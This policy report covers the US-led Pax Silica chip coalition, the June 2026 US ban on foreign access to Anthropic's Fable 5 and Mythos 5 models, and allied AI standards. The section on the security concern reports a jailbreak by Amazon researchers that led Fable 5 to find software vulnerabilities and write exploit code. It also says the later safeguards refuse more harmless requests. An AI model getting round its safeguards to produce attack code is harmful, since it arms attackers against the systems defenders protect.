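| Week of 23 June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

Helberg expected the June summit in Washington to bring the total to 24 signatories. ITIF counted 25 in August, and de Leeuw and Rezvani gave the same number in December.

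Among the newer members, the Gulf states bring money and energy, Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan bring minerals, and India brings engineers and a very large market. India had no part in the December launch, and some Indians worried that their country had missed a chance to shape the group. It joined on the last day of its own AI summit, sooner than the Carnegie Endowment had expected.

The Netherlands is the most important addition because of ASML. Trade minister Sjoerdsma signed in Washington on 23 June and lobbied against the MATCH Act during the same visit (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). He told the Americans that the two countries agreed on keeping sensitive technology from leaking, but that cooperation had to be voluntary and equal, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*荷兰正式加入美方主导的所谓“硅和平”机制*, 2026). Joining evidently did not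 commit the Netherlands to American policy on older lithography machines, and it did not persuade Congress to drop the MATCH Act.

The EU signed two days later. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites more resilient chip supplies and new business for European companies as reasons for signing, and presents international cooperation as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". According to Tao's account of a Euronews report, France saw a contradiction because the EU also wants to reduce its reliance on American suppliers, and French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

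Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands had all signed before the EU did. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, argues that a fragmented Europe is easier for Washington to manage and that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining position. This pattern reflects the "America First" preference for separate negotiations, even within a coalition.

### Taiwan and Canada

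Taiwan, which makes almost all leading AI chips, has not signed the Pax Silica declaration. It attended the launch as an observer, along with Canada, the EU and the OECD. In January 2026 it endorsed the declaration in a joint statement with the United States, and Chinese media have since described Taiwan as a non-signatory supporter.

Diplomacy probably explains why Taiwan is not a signatory. Hardly any signatories recognise Taiwan as a state, and China might punish governments that sign alongside it. The arrangement lets Taiwanese officials and companies cooperate without forcing Singapore or Germany to take a position on Taiwan's status. But it leaves the most important supplier outside a group formed to protect AI supplies.

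Canada's observer status is harder to explain because the country is a US treaty ally with large mineral deposits, and the Diffusion Rule had exempted it from chip limits. One possible reason is that its relations with Washington were poor when Pax Silica began, after a year of tariffs and President Trump's talk of annexation.

### The fund and the Panama cargo project

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund. The money would support minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and the department hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that a search of federal records could not establish that Congress had approved, or the department had spent, any of the $250 million.

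Even the full amount would be small. In 2025 the Pentagon put $400 million into MP Materials, a single American rare earth company. The fund could finance studies, or take on enough risk to attract private lenders to a few projects. It could not pay for a chain of refineries, so its value depends mostly on how much other investors contribute.

The Panama project, called the Silicon Highway, has a more definite purpose. On 12 August the State Department invited bids to build an AI-assisted system for checking cargo, starting in Panama and possibly extending to other countries. The system would work roughly as follows:

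1. A shipper files records that carry cryptographic protection, such as a digital signature, so that others can detect later changes.
2. Software compares the cargo manifest with customs declarations and shipping records, and estimates the risk that something is wrong.
3. Cargo that qualifies gets faster processing, which leaves inspectors more time for suspicious shipments.

Customs decisions would remain subject to national law. Bureaucracy Times asks who would have access to the commercial data, and how a company could correct an error that made it lose trusted status. The State Department has not publicly answered either question.

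The system could make forged papers easier to catch, but a signed declaration could still be false. It would also do little about goods that change hands after a lawful delivery, as the rack of Nvidia chips found in Shanghai may have done. Panama is far from the reported smuggling routes through Southeast Asia and the Gulf, and most AI servers travel by air. It is a reasonable place for a trial because many ships pass through the canal, but a trial there would not stop much chip smuggling.

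The correct figure for the project's cost is $50 million, though reports have ranged as high as $50 billion. The State Department's notice, DFOP0019193, caps an award at $50 million and allows up to three awards. The department has told applicants that the $50 million covers both Panama and any expansion. The public listing gives the estimated total funding as $0, a discrepancy the department has not explained.

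Applicants had only eight days to respond. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that the department had chosen anyone or that work had begun. The Senate Appropriations Committee has asked the department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, which suggests that legislators want a clearer plan before providing much money.

### The Philippine industrial site

The largest proposed project is an industrial and data centre hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. It would cover about 16 square kilometres. The Philippine government has agreed to develop it as part of Pax Silica.

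The Philippines already has some industry to build on. It assembles and tests chips, and it is the world's second-largest nickel producer, though most of the ore goes to China. Chivvis and colleagues valued the Philippines mainly for its location, and a working hub would also give it a place in the supply chain. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* adds that the initiative could change the region's security arrangements, citing the Philippines as an example. The United States is already bound by treaty to defend the Philippines, but the hub would give it more to lose there.

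Many Filipinos oppose the plan. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that protesters gathered outside the American embassy in Manila on 13 August, and that tens of thousands of people were demonstrating by November. More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Farmers, students and other opponents fear that the hub would strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

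The government estimates that the site could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for 600,000 people at 150 litres each. Actual use may be much lower, depending on which factories come and how the data centres cool their chips, but local people have good reason to ask for a figure before construction starts.

The protests also matter to the other members, because a hub of this size takes many years to build and the Philippines elects a new president in May 2028. If the project is still this unpopular then, a candidate could win votes by promising to cancel it, since people near New Clark City would give up land and water while Japan or the United States gained a supplier outside China. Rodrigo Duterte's presidency, from 2016 to 2022, showed how quickly a new leader can move the country closer to China.

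### The AI Opportunity Statement

In June 2026 Washington added a second text, the AI Opportunity Statement, also known as the Declaration on AI Opportunity. ITIF reports that 35 countries have signed it and that it aims to widen access to AI, speed up AI development and deployment, and improve digital infrastructure. The Pax Silica Declaration has only 25 signatories, so at least ten of these countries have not signed it. Some governments that hesitate to join an American supply chain group are apparently still willing to endorse the expansion of AI.

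The statement is also part of an American effort to win support for light regulation. The Trump administration has long criticised the EU's AI rules, and it hopes to use Pax Silica to promote rules that favour innovation, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times and Euronews. If many countries kept their rules light, American companies could sell nearly the same product in all of them, and a government that wanted stricter tests would be more isolated.

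O'Keefe and Amodei wanted coalitions with common safety rules. Pax Silica has the chips and many of the countries they had in mind, but its founding declaration sets no safety standard. Signatories refer to "trustworthy systems" without defining them. A safety condition would have slowed recruitment, and the administration probably didn't want one anyway.

The statement will probably have little practical effect in Europe, because the EU's AI Act is law and a diplomatic text cannot change it. Countries that have not yet written AI laws may be easier to influence.

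### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the seven original signatories, along with Qatar, the UAE and India, signed a more detailed text at what the State Department called a founders' retreat in San Francisco. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the department as saying the coalition now has "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

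The baseline is a shared description of what members should protect. It has two parts:

- **Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, materials and know-how, as well as the parts and production methods behind them. A technology can qualify if its theft or transfer to a hostile actor would bring that actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage".
- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms that support AI supply chains or essential services.

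The signatories also proposed five working groups, which would cover "pro-innovation" regulation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chain cooperation, secure industrial and shipping hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. The groups could turn the description into lists of particular goods, but the signatories have not yet agreed on a common control list or binding export limits.

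Several EU governments found the definitions too broad and asked for objective criteria. Almost any advanced machine could give its owner some economic leverage, so Washington could cite the declaration when asking the Netherlands to stop selling an older lithography machine to China. The same governments worried about their freedom to regulate AI, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). They also remembered how the Diffusion Rule had split the EU.

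The American draft referred to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. Most researchers use superintelligence to mean a system far more capable than people, and it is not a term in EU law. The Commission asked for a clarification, and the final text has a footnote explaining that some participants understand the term as artificial intelligence.

EU governments did not authorise the Commission to negotiate until 11 November, too late for it to sign on the 15th. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within the week. According to de Leeuw and Rezvani, the Netherlands was still only about to sign in early December. There were no reports by then that the other three had signed.

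### Beijing's response

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded the day after the San Francisco signing, saying that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' companies of markets.

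Pax Silica is partly exclusive, but in practice much less so than either Helberg's language or Beijing's criticism suggests. Its members want to buy less from China, and nobody expects Washington to invite China to join. But they have not promised to stop trading with China, and some have also joined the AI organisation that China leads.

The argument about cost is stronger. Relying on a second refinery outside China usually costs more than buying from the existing one in China, and members pay the difference as a kind of insurance. But Beijing makes the same choice when it tells Chinese chipmakers to buy domestic equipment.

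Ding Chun, a specialist on Europe at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times that the United States could impose its rules on Europe and press it to buy American products. He also doubted that the United States treats its allies as equals. This is the most effective Chinese criticism because European governments make much the same complaint about the MATCH Act.

### What membership has changed

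The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the initiative as novel, though not the first of its kind. Since 2022, for example, the Minerals Security Partnership has brought the United States and other rich economies together to finance mines and refineries. Pax Silica covers far more of the AI stack and includes Gulf states with money to invest, but after a year it has mostly produced signed agreements.

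Pax Silica's best prospects are probably in minerals. The formula from Clayton and colleagues shows why even modest projects could help. Suppose a buyer gets 90 per cent of an input from China and can switch suppliers fairly easily (σ = 3). If China stopped selling, the buyer's costs would rise to 3.16 times their former level. If new refineries in member countries had first cut China's share to 80 per cent, costs would rise to only 2.24 times that level. Rare earths are harder to replace, so both the losses and the benefit of another supplier would be larger. With σ = 2, the same cut in China's share would reduce the rise from 10 times the former level to 5 times.

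Coalition members could make such a change without a treaty, since a company needs only financing and reliable customers to build a refinery. A member can also leave without ruining the project for the others. But refineries take years to build and may lose money whenever China lowers its prices, so investors will want long contracts or guaranteed prices. The founding declaration mentions "incentives" but does not provide any.

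Pax Silica is much less effective at denying technology to China, because that requires the main suppliers to withhold the same goods, and the ten San Francisco signatories include neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan. The United States and Japan supplied about 70 per cent of chipmaking equipment around 2020. By the same formula, with σ = 3, withholding that share would multiply a Chinese buyer's costs by 1.8, or by 3.2 if the Dutch also took part. A Dutch signature would therefore be valuable, but only if the members agreed on which machines to withhold. So far, the 2023 understanding among three governments has restricted more trade than Pax Silica, which has 25 signatories.

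Members might also hope for better access to American technology. The UAE's experience seems to support this, since it signed in January and won its exemption from individual chip licences in July. In June Helberg told The National that Washington greatly valued the relationship, and praised the Emirati government's courage during "this incredibly trying time". But the UAE had also promised enormous investments and tighter security, and Israel signed earlier without getting the same exemption.

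Singapore's experience is clearer evidence that membership brings no special protection. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day the Commerce Department released a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore. The department may well have had good reason, given the reports of smuggling there, but Singapore had only three days' notice and might have had more if membership had counted for much.

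This is partly because different parts of the American government control the incentives and the penalties. Helberg's office at the State Department recruits members, the Commerce Department decides who can buy chips, and Congress wrote the MATCH Act. Helberg can promise to "endeavor" to provide access, but he cannot guarantee that the Commerce Department or Congress will cooperate.

In Pax Silica, Washington did not commit to the kind of self-restraint that pays off in Clayton and colleagues' model. It could have promised, for example, to give members 90 days' notice before imposing new licence rules on them, or to consult them before cutting off a service they use. In June 2026, the month the EU and the Netherlands joined, Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models.

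## The June 2026 ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models

Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had extra safeguards to block dangerous requests. Allied governments had wanted such a model since April, when an earlier version of Mythos showed what attackers might soon be able to do. Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) reported that Canada, the EU and Japan were among those seeking access to protect their own systems.

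### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

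Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

A second letter on 26 June made an exception that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 named American companies and government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exception also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

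On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's own list of promises, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), goes further and includes early government access to new models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, as well as computing power for government research.

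Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations at first, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to add others at home and abroad. Anthropic had earlier planned to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Washington and Anthropic settled all these terms without allied governments, which gained no right to a warning before any future ban.

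### How an export control came to cover the use of a model

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, in which officials privately tell one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Most export controls are published regulations that apply to every company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

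Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials had never before used these grounds against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

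Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. When an engineer in Munich asks Fable 5 to check some code, the model stays on its server in the United States and only the answer goes to Munich. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked this power. The November rule on rented chips mostly doesn't depend on whether remote use is an export, because it controls the delivery of chips to a data centre.

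An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. Lutnick withdrew the controls before a court ruled on whether they were lawful, so companies still don't know how far the department's authority extends.

The wording about foreigners may reflect American law more than American intentions. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that export controls were the only tool officials could use immediately, and that these controls naturally distinguish between Americans and foreigners. No agency has the power to recall an AI model the way regulators can recall a drug. To use emergency economic powers, President Trump would have had to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to stopping it. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the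 models voluntarily for all users and given it about ninety minutes to respond.

### Was the security concern justified?

The government acted after Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Senior officials wanted the model withdrawn as a result. They had some reason to worry, because Fable 5 was built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and a more complete jailbreak could have given anyone a powerful tool for cyberattacks.

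Anthropic argued that this jailbreak revealed very little. When it repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If this is correct, the ban could not have kept the capability from China, because anyone there could already download a model that had it.

Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, though there is some outside support for it. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later regarded the document that caused the alarm as misleading. Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested its safeguards before and after its June changes and agreed that they were extremely strong. The new safeguards block the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but they also refuse harmless requests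 from programmers more often.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", as Mishcon de Reya recounts. There is no public proof that this dispute led to the ban. But the suspicion was hard to dispel, in the United States and abroad, because the letter was secret and gave no reason.

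### Allied defenders without Mythos

The immediate economic harm was small. European companies could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that leading American models are not yet deeply embedded in European public administration or critical infrastructure.

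The ban was more serious for organisations that defend networks. A hospital or power company can use a model like Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses in its software before an attacker discovers them. Christakis observes that the order restricted access by nationality instead of by the danger people posed. It denied the model to French and British defenders but did not restrict American criminals.

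The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among those cut off. But ENISA was still negotiating for access days earlier, according to the article, so it may have lost the prospect of using Mythos rather than access it already had.

American defenders regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while allied defenders remained cut off. This complicates the argument that the ban treated everyone alike. The shutdown on 12 June affected Americans and foreigners equally, but once Washington had time to decide who should get the model first, it chose American organisations. ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

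### The British request and the G7 meeting

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the first weekend asking for an exception for British citizens and companies. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. An American official called exempting any country, even a member of the Group of Seven (G7), "completely illogical", according to a New York Post report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the controls for the whole world, which is what happened with Fable 5.

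The refusal is more understandable if Washington really believed the safeguards had failed, since a British user could misuse the model as easily as anyone else. It was still a poor return for Britain's help, because the UK's AI Security Institute was among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Newsday (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the United States' recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if their services can be switched off like a light.

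The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved foreigners access to the most advanced American models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that the partners could be countries or companies. A scheme for countries would give allied governments a recognised status, while one for companies would let Washington select individual banks or utilities without including their governments.

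French politicians reacted most strongly. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said on 16 June that France could not rely solely on the goodwill of certain partners for its AI models. Politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left called for more national control over AI. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". A German member of the European Parliament, Alexandra Geese, said it showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy.

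Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the ban showed the danger of depending too heavily on particular models, according to *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, attended the G7 session on AI as a guest. South Korea had started reducing its dependence before the ban, and in August 2025 it chose five teams to develop national AI models.

### What governments have done since June

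Most of the programmes that politicians cited after the ban already existed. Hours before Lutnick's letter, Crawford and colleagues published their survey, which found governments on three continents determined not to leave AI to Washington and Beijing. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, reports that about 46 countries were putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026. Few of these can have started in the three weeks between the letter and his article.

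| Programme | Before the ban | Since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories (very large computing centres) | Up to five planned, with €20 billion, since February 2025 | Seven planned, for about €30 billion |
| EU technology sovereignty package | Presented in early June 2026 | Needs approval from the European Parliament and national governments |
| Mistral, France's leading AI developer | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025, mostly from ASML | French state adopts a model based on its technology |
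| Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany | Merger announced in April 2026 | Cohere reports strong interest from abroad |
| Canada's partnerships with Germany and the EU | Free trade agreement with the EU; AI cooperation framework and Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany since February 2026 | Canada joins the EU's supercomputing programme; digital trade agreement with the EU concluded but not in force |

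The EU's gigafactory plan has grown. AI Frontiers reported in June that the EU had been scaling it down. In November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told European leaders there would be seven sites costing about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The ban may have helped win support for the larger figure, but it is hard to say how much, since the EU had plenty of other reasons to want more computing power.

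Even €30 billion over several years is modest, at roughly a twentieth of the more than $700 billion in capital investments that Brookings expects five American technology companies to make in 2026 alone. The sites would also probably run on American-designed chips, which need export licences from Washington. A gigafactory would therefore protect a European developer against losing access to an American model, but not against losing access to the chips.

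Public procurement has changed more quickly. The French government announced the model based on Mistral's technology four days after the ban. On the same day, Lecornu said that France's domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace the American software firm Palantir. Governments rarely choose an intelligence supplier in four days, so the ban probably affected the timing of that announcement more than the decision. Rules for the whole EU will take longer. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission intended partly to guide public purchases of cloud services, had been delayed repeatedly before June. At the G7, Macron also promised more money for French AI, though his promise is weaker evidence of change than a contract or a budget would be.

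The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha is the best-known example of middle powers combining their resources. Fortune (2026) reported the announcement on 24 April, seven weeks before the ban. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) is dated 14 February, so neither the merger nor the alliance was a response to Lutnick's letter. However, Cohere's chief AI scientist, Joelle Pineau, said the restrictions had brought the company a great deal of interest from abroad.

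### The EU–Canada agreements

The clearest new step came on 30 October, when the EU and Canada announced an "Alliance for the Future". Despite its name, it is a partnership with no defence commitment like NATO's. *Canada and the European Union's Joint Statement (2026)* commits them to work together on "trusted and sovereign" cloud and computing infrastructure, data, models and software. They also want to recognise each other's AI safety assessments, so that developers would not have to repeat the same tests in both places.

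Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, found that only three of the technology announcements had gone beyond proposals: the digital trade agreement, a pact between competition authorities, and Canada's membership of the EU supercomputing programme. The supercomputing programme will affect AI most directly because it gives Canadian companies access to European machines, but it cannot give either side a model as capable as Mythos 5.

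AI Frontiers suggests two further ways for middle powers to gain leverage. They could pool their purchases, as Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain did to build the Eurofighter aircraft. They could also offer American developers the data centres they need. Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, which shows how valuable an alternative site could be.

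A large data centre in Europe would give a developer a reason to argue against the next ban, but Anthropic opposed the June order and still had to obey it. Any leverage from the data centre would therefore have to work on the American government, which might care more if a ban disrupted American companies' own operations in Europe. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have stronger leverage through chipmaking equipment and memory.

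### Polls on trust in the United States and China

Public distrust of the United States on AI also predates the ban. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and Americans separately, on how much they trusted different powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

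China's low score suggests that people who distrust Washington do not automatically prefer Beijing. Still, the question was about regulation, and someone may trust a country's products without trusting its rules.

In a November 2025 poll for the European Council on Foreign Relations, only 16 per cent of respondents in the EU countries surveyed described the United States as an ally that shared their country's interests and values. The other options were a necessary partner, a rival and an adversary. The poll didn't cover technology, and people who regard the United States as a necessary partner may be willing to keep buying its AI.

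Companies are more practical about sovereignty. In a survey by the cloud provider CUDO Compute, 46 per cent of British organisations were keeping AI work in home markets because of geopolitical instability, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. However, 43 per cent said that cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty (Birchall, 2026, *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*). CUDO could benefit from concern about sovereignty, so the 43 per cent figure is more convincing than the 46 per cent figure.

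All three surveys measured opinion before the ban, so they show that trust was already low but not whether the ban reduced it further.

### Did allies get the next models?

Since June, allies have received many American models, but no general agreement sets out their rights to them. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners approved by Washington (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). The restriction was a request rather than an export control, and a wider release was due later. Even so, it meant that a European company could not avoid delays simply by switching from one American developer to another.

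NATO's leaders were thinking about access to models with strong cyber capabilities when they met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the official programme barely mentioned the subject. The allies had a treaty and could discuss access at the summit, but Washington still decided it case by case.

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations got access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. Anthropic has not explained the decision, and there is no public evidence that the US government requested it. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release that month.

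Britain's exclusion did not last. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. Britain's access therefore seems to depend on each developer's choices rather than on a permanent right.

Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington in late June to sign the Pax Silica Declaration while Fable 5 was still offline. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal one, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026). The EU did get informal assurances that joining would not oblige it to copy American chip export controls. As of October, the G7's trusted partners idea had not led to looser controls on models.

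### How lasting is the damage?

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution expects the ban to harm American technology exports for years and undermine the administration's program for exporting American AI. He compares it to Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of documents on American surveillance, which happened while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The Obama administration responded by declassifying information and tightening its surveillance rules, but distrust persisted. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

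The comparison is good evidence that political distrust can last, but weaker evidence that customers leave. European cloud companies' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to about 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there, according to Synergy Research Group. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 per cent of that market. Many Europeans objected to American surveillance but still bought American cloud services because the alternatives were less attractive, and AI customers may do the same.

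Unlike surveillance, the ban stopped customers from using a service. Cloud companies often promise that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows less than nine hours of failure a year. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than eighteen days. A company that depends on such a model now has a practical reason to keep a second supplier ready, whatever it thinks of American politics. An open-weight model, including a Chinese one, can serve as that backup.

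AI Frontiers was more optimistic about the short term. It predicted on 19 June that the two sides would settle, partly because Anthropic needed its foreign employees to develop new models, and they did so within two weeks. It also expected little economic harm unless restrictions continued and the gap between American models and their alternatives grew. This remains the best account of the direct cost, but the indirect costs could be larger if governments and companies now avoid relying on American AI.

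Christakis and Reiners reject the idea that Washington was using a "kill switch" against Europe. Christakis thinks officials may have responded to a real security concern with the wrong legal tool, and criticises the secrecy and the failure to warn allies. Reiners calls the ban a kneejerk reaction and notes that Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce allies than shutting down its own companies' products. Americans lost access to the models too, which fits their view better than the theory of a planned attack on Europe.

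For a government deciding how much to depend on American AI, however, the motive matters less than the chance of another interruption. Clayton and colleagues' model concerns deliberate coercion, but an accidental cutoff gives a country much the same reason to build alternatives. An accidental cutoff may even be harder to prevent, because a country can avoid provoking a hegemon that makes clear demands, whereas Britain did not cause this ban and had no way to end it.

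Better procedures would reduce that risk and still let Washington keep its security powers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for options between inaction and a complete shutdown. In this case, officials could have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique while trusted defenders, including allied ones, kept using Mythos 5. Reiners wants Washington to guarantee Europeans access to American AI. A full guarantee would be hard to honour if a model proved dangerous. Washington could more easily keep a promise to warn allies and apply the same conditions to their defenders as to American ones.

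## Common standards, model testing and military AI among allies

The EU and Canada can recognise each other's safety assessments only if they agree on how to test a model. Such agreements cost far less than a chip factory, and the United States has more allies to make them with than China does. Shared standards and tests should therefore be among the easier benefits to get from an alliance network.

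### How a standard becomes a market advantage

A technical standard is a published description of how to make, test or manage something. Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, write many of the general AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. Their members are national standards organisations, which send experts, many from companies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are governments, writes standards for telecommunications and some uses of AI. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopt SC 42 standards and write others to support EU law, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*.

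Most standards are voluntary, but they still help a company whose product already meets them, because its competitors have to change theirs. The company may also collect royalties if the standard uses its patents. The advantage grows once a law or a large customer requires the standard.

*Strategic technology competition revisited* (Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, 2025) describes China's 2003 plan to require every wireless device sold in the country to include WAPI, a Chinese alternative to Wi-Fi's security protocol. Only a small group of Chinese companies had the encryption algorithm, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them. The United States objected that this was a trade barrier, and China suspended the plan in 2004. In 2006 the members of ISO and the IEC voted against making WAPI an international standard.

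WAPI lost the international vote, but Chinese government departments still require it. If a ministry wants to buy 10,000 laptops, a Chinese manufacturer that already supports WAPI can bid at once, while a foreign one may first have to add and test a feature that few customers elsewhere use.

In October 2025 China published a voluntary standard for grading how well an organisation manages AI risks. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, warns that state-linked and large private customers may soon ask European suppliers for an assessment against it. The Chinese standard draws on an ISO/IEC standard that Europe has also adopted, so suppliers could reuse some of their existing work.

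The EU gives companies a legal reason to follow its standards. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have a quality management system. If a provider follows a European standard that the European Commission has approved for the purpose, authorities presume that the provider meets the corresponding parts of the law. Before approving a standard, the Commission checks that it reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*.

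In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the EU AI Act. Digital Policy Alert lists the standard as applicable from 14 October. A South Korean provider can still show compliance without following it, but must then do more itself to prove that it complies.

### Committee posts and votes

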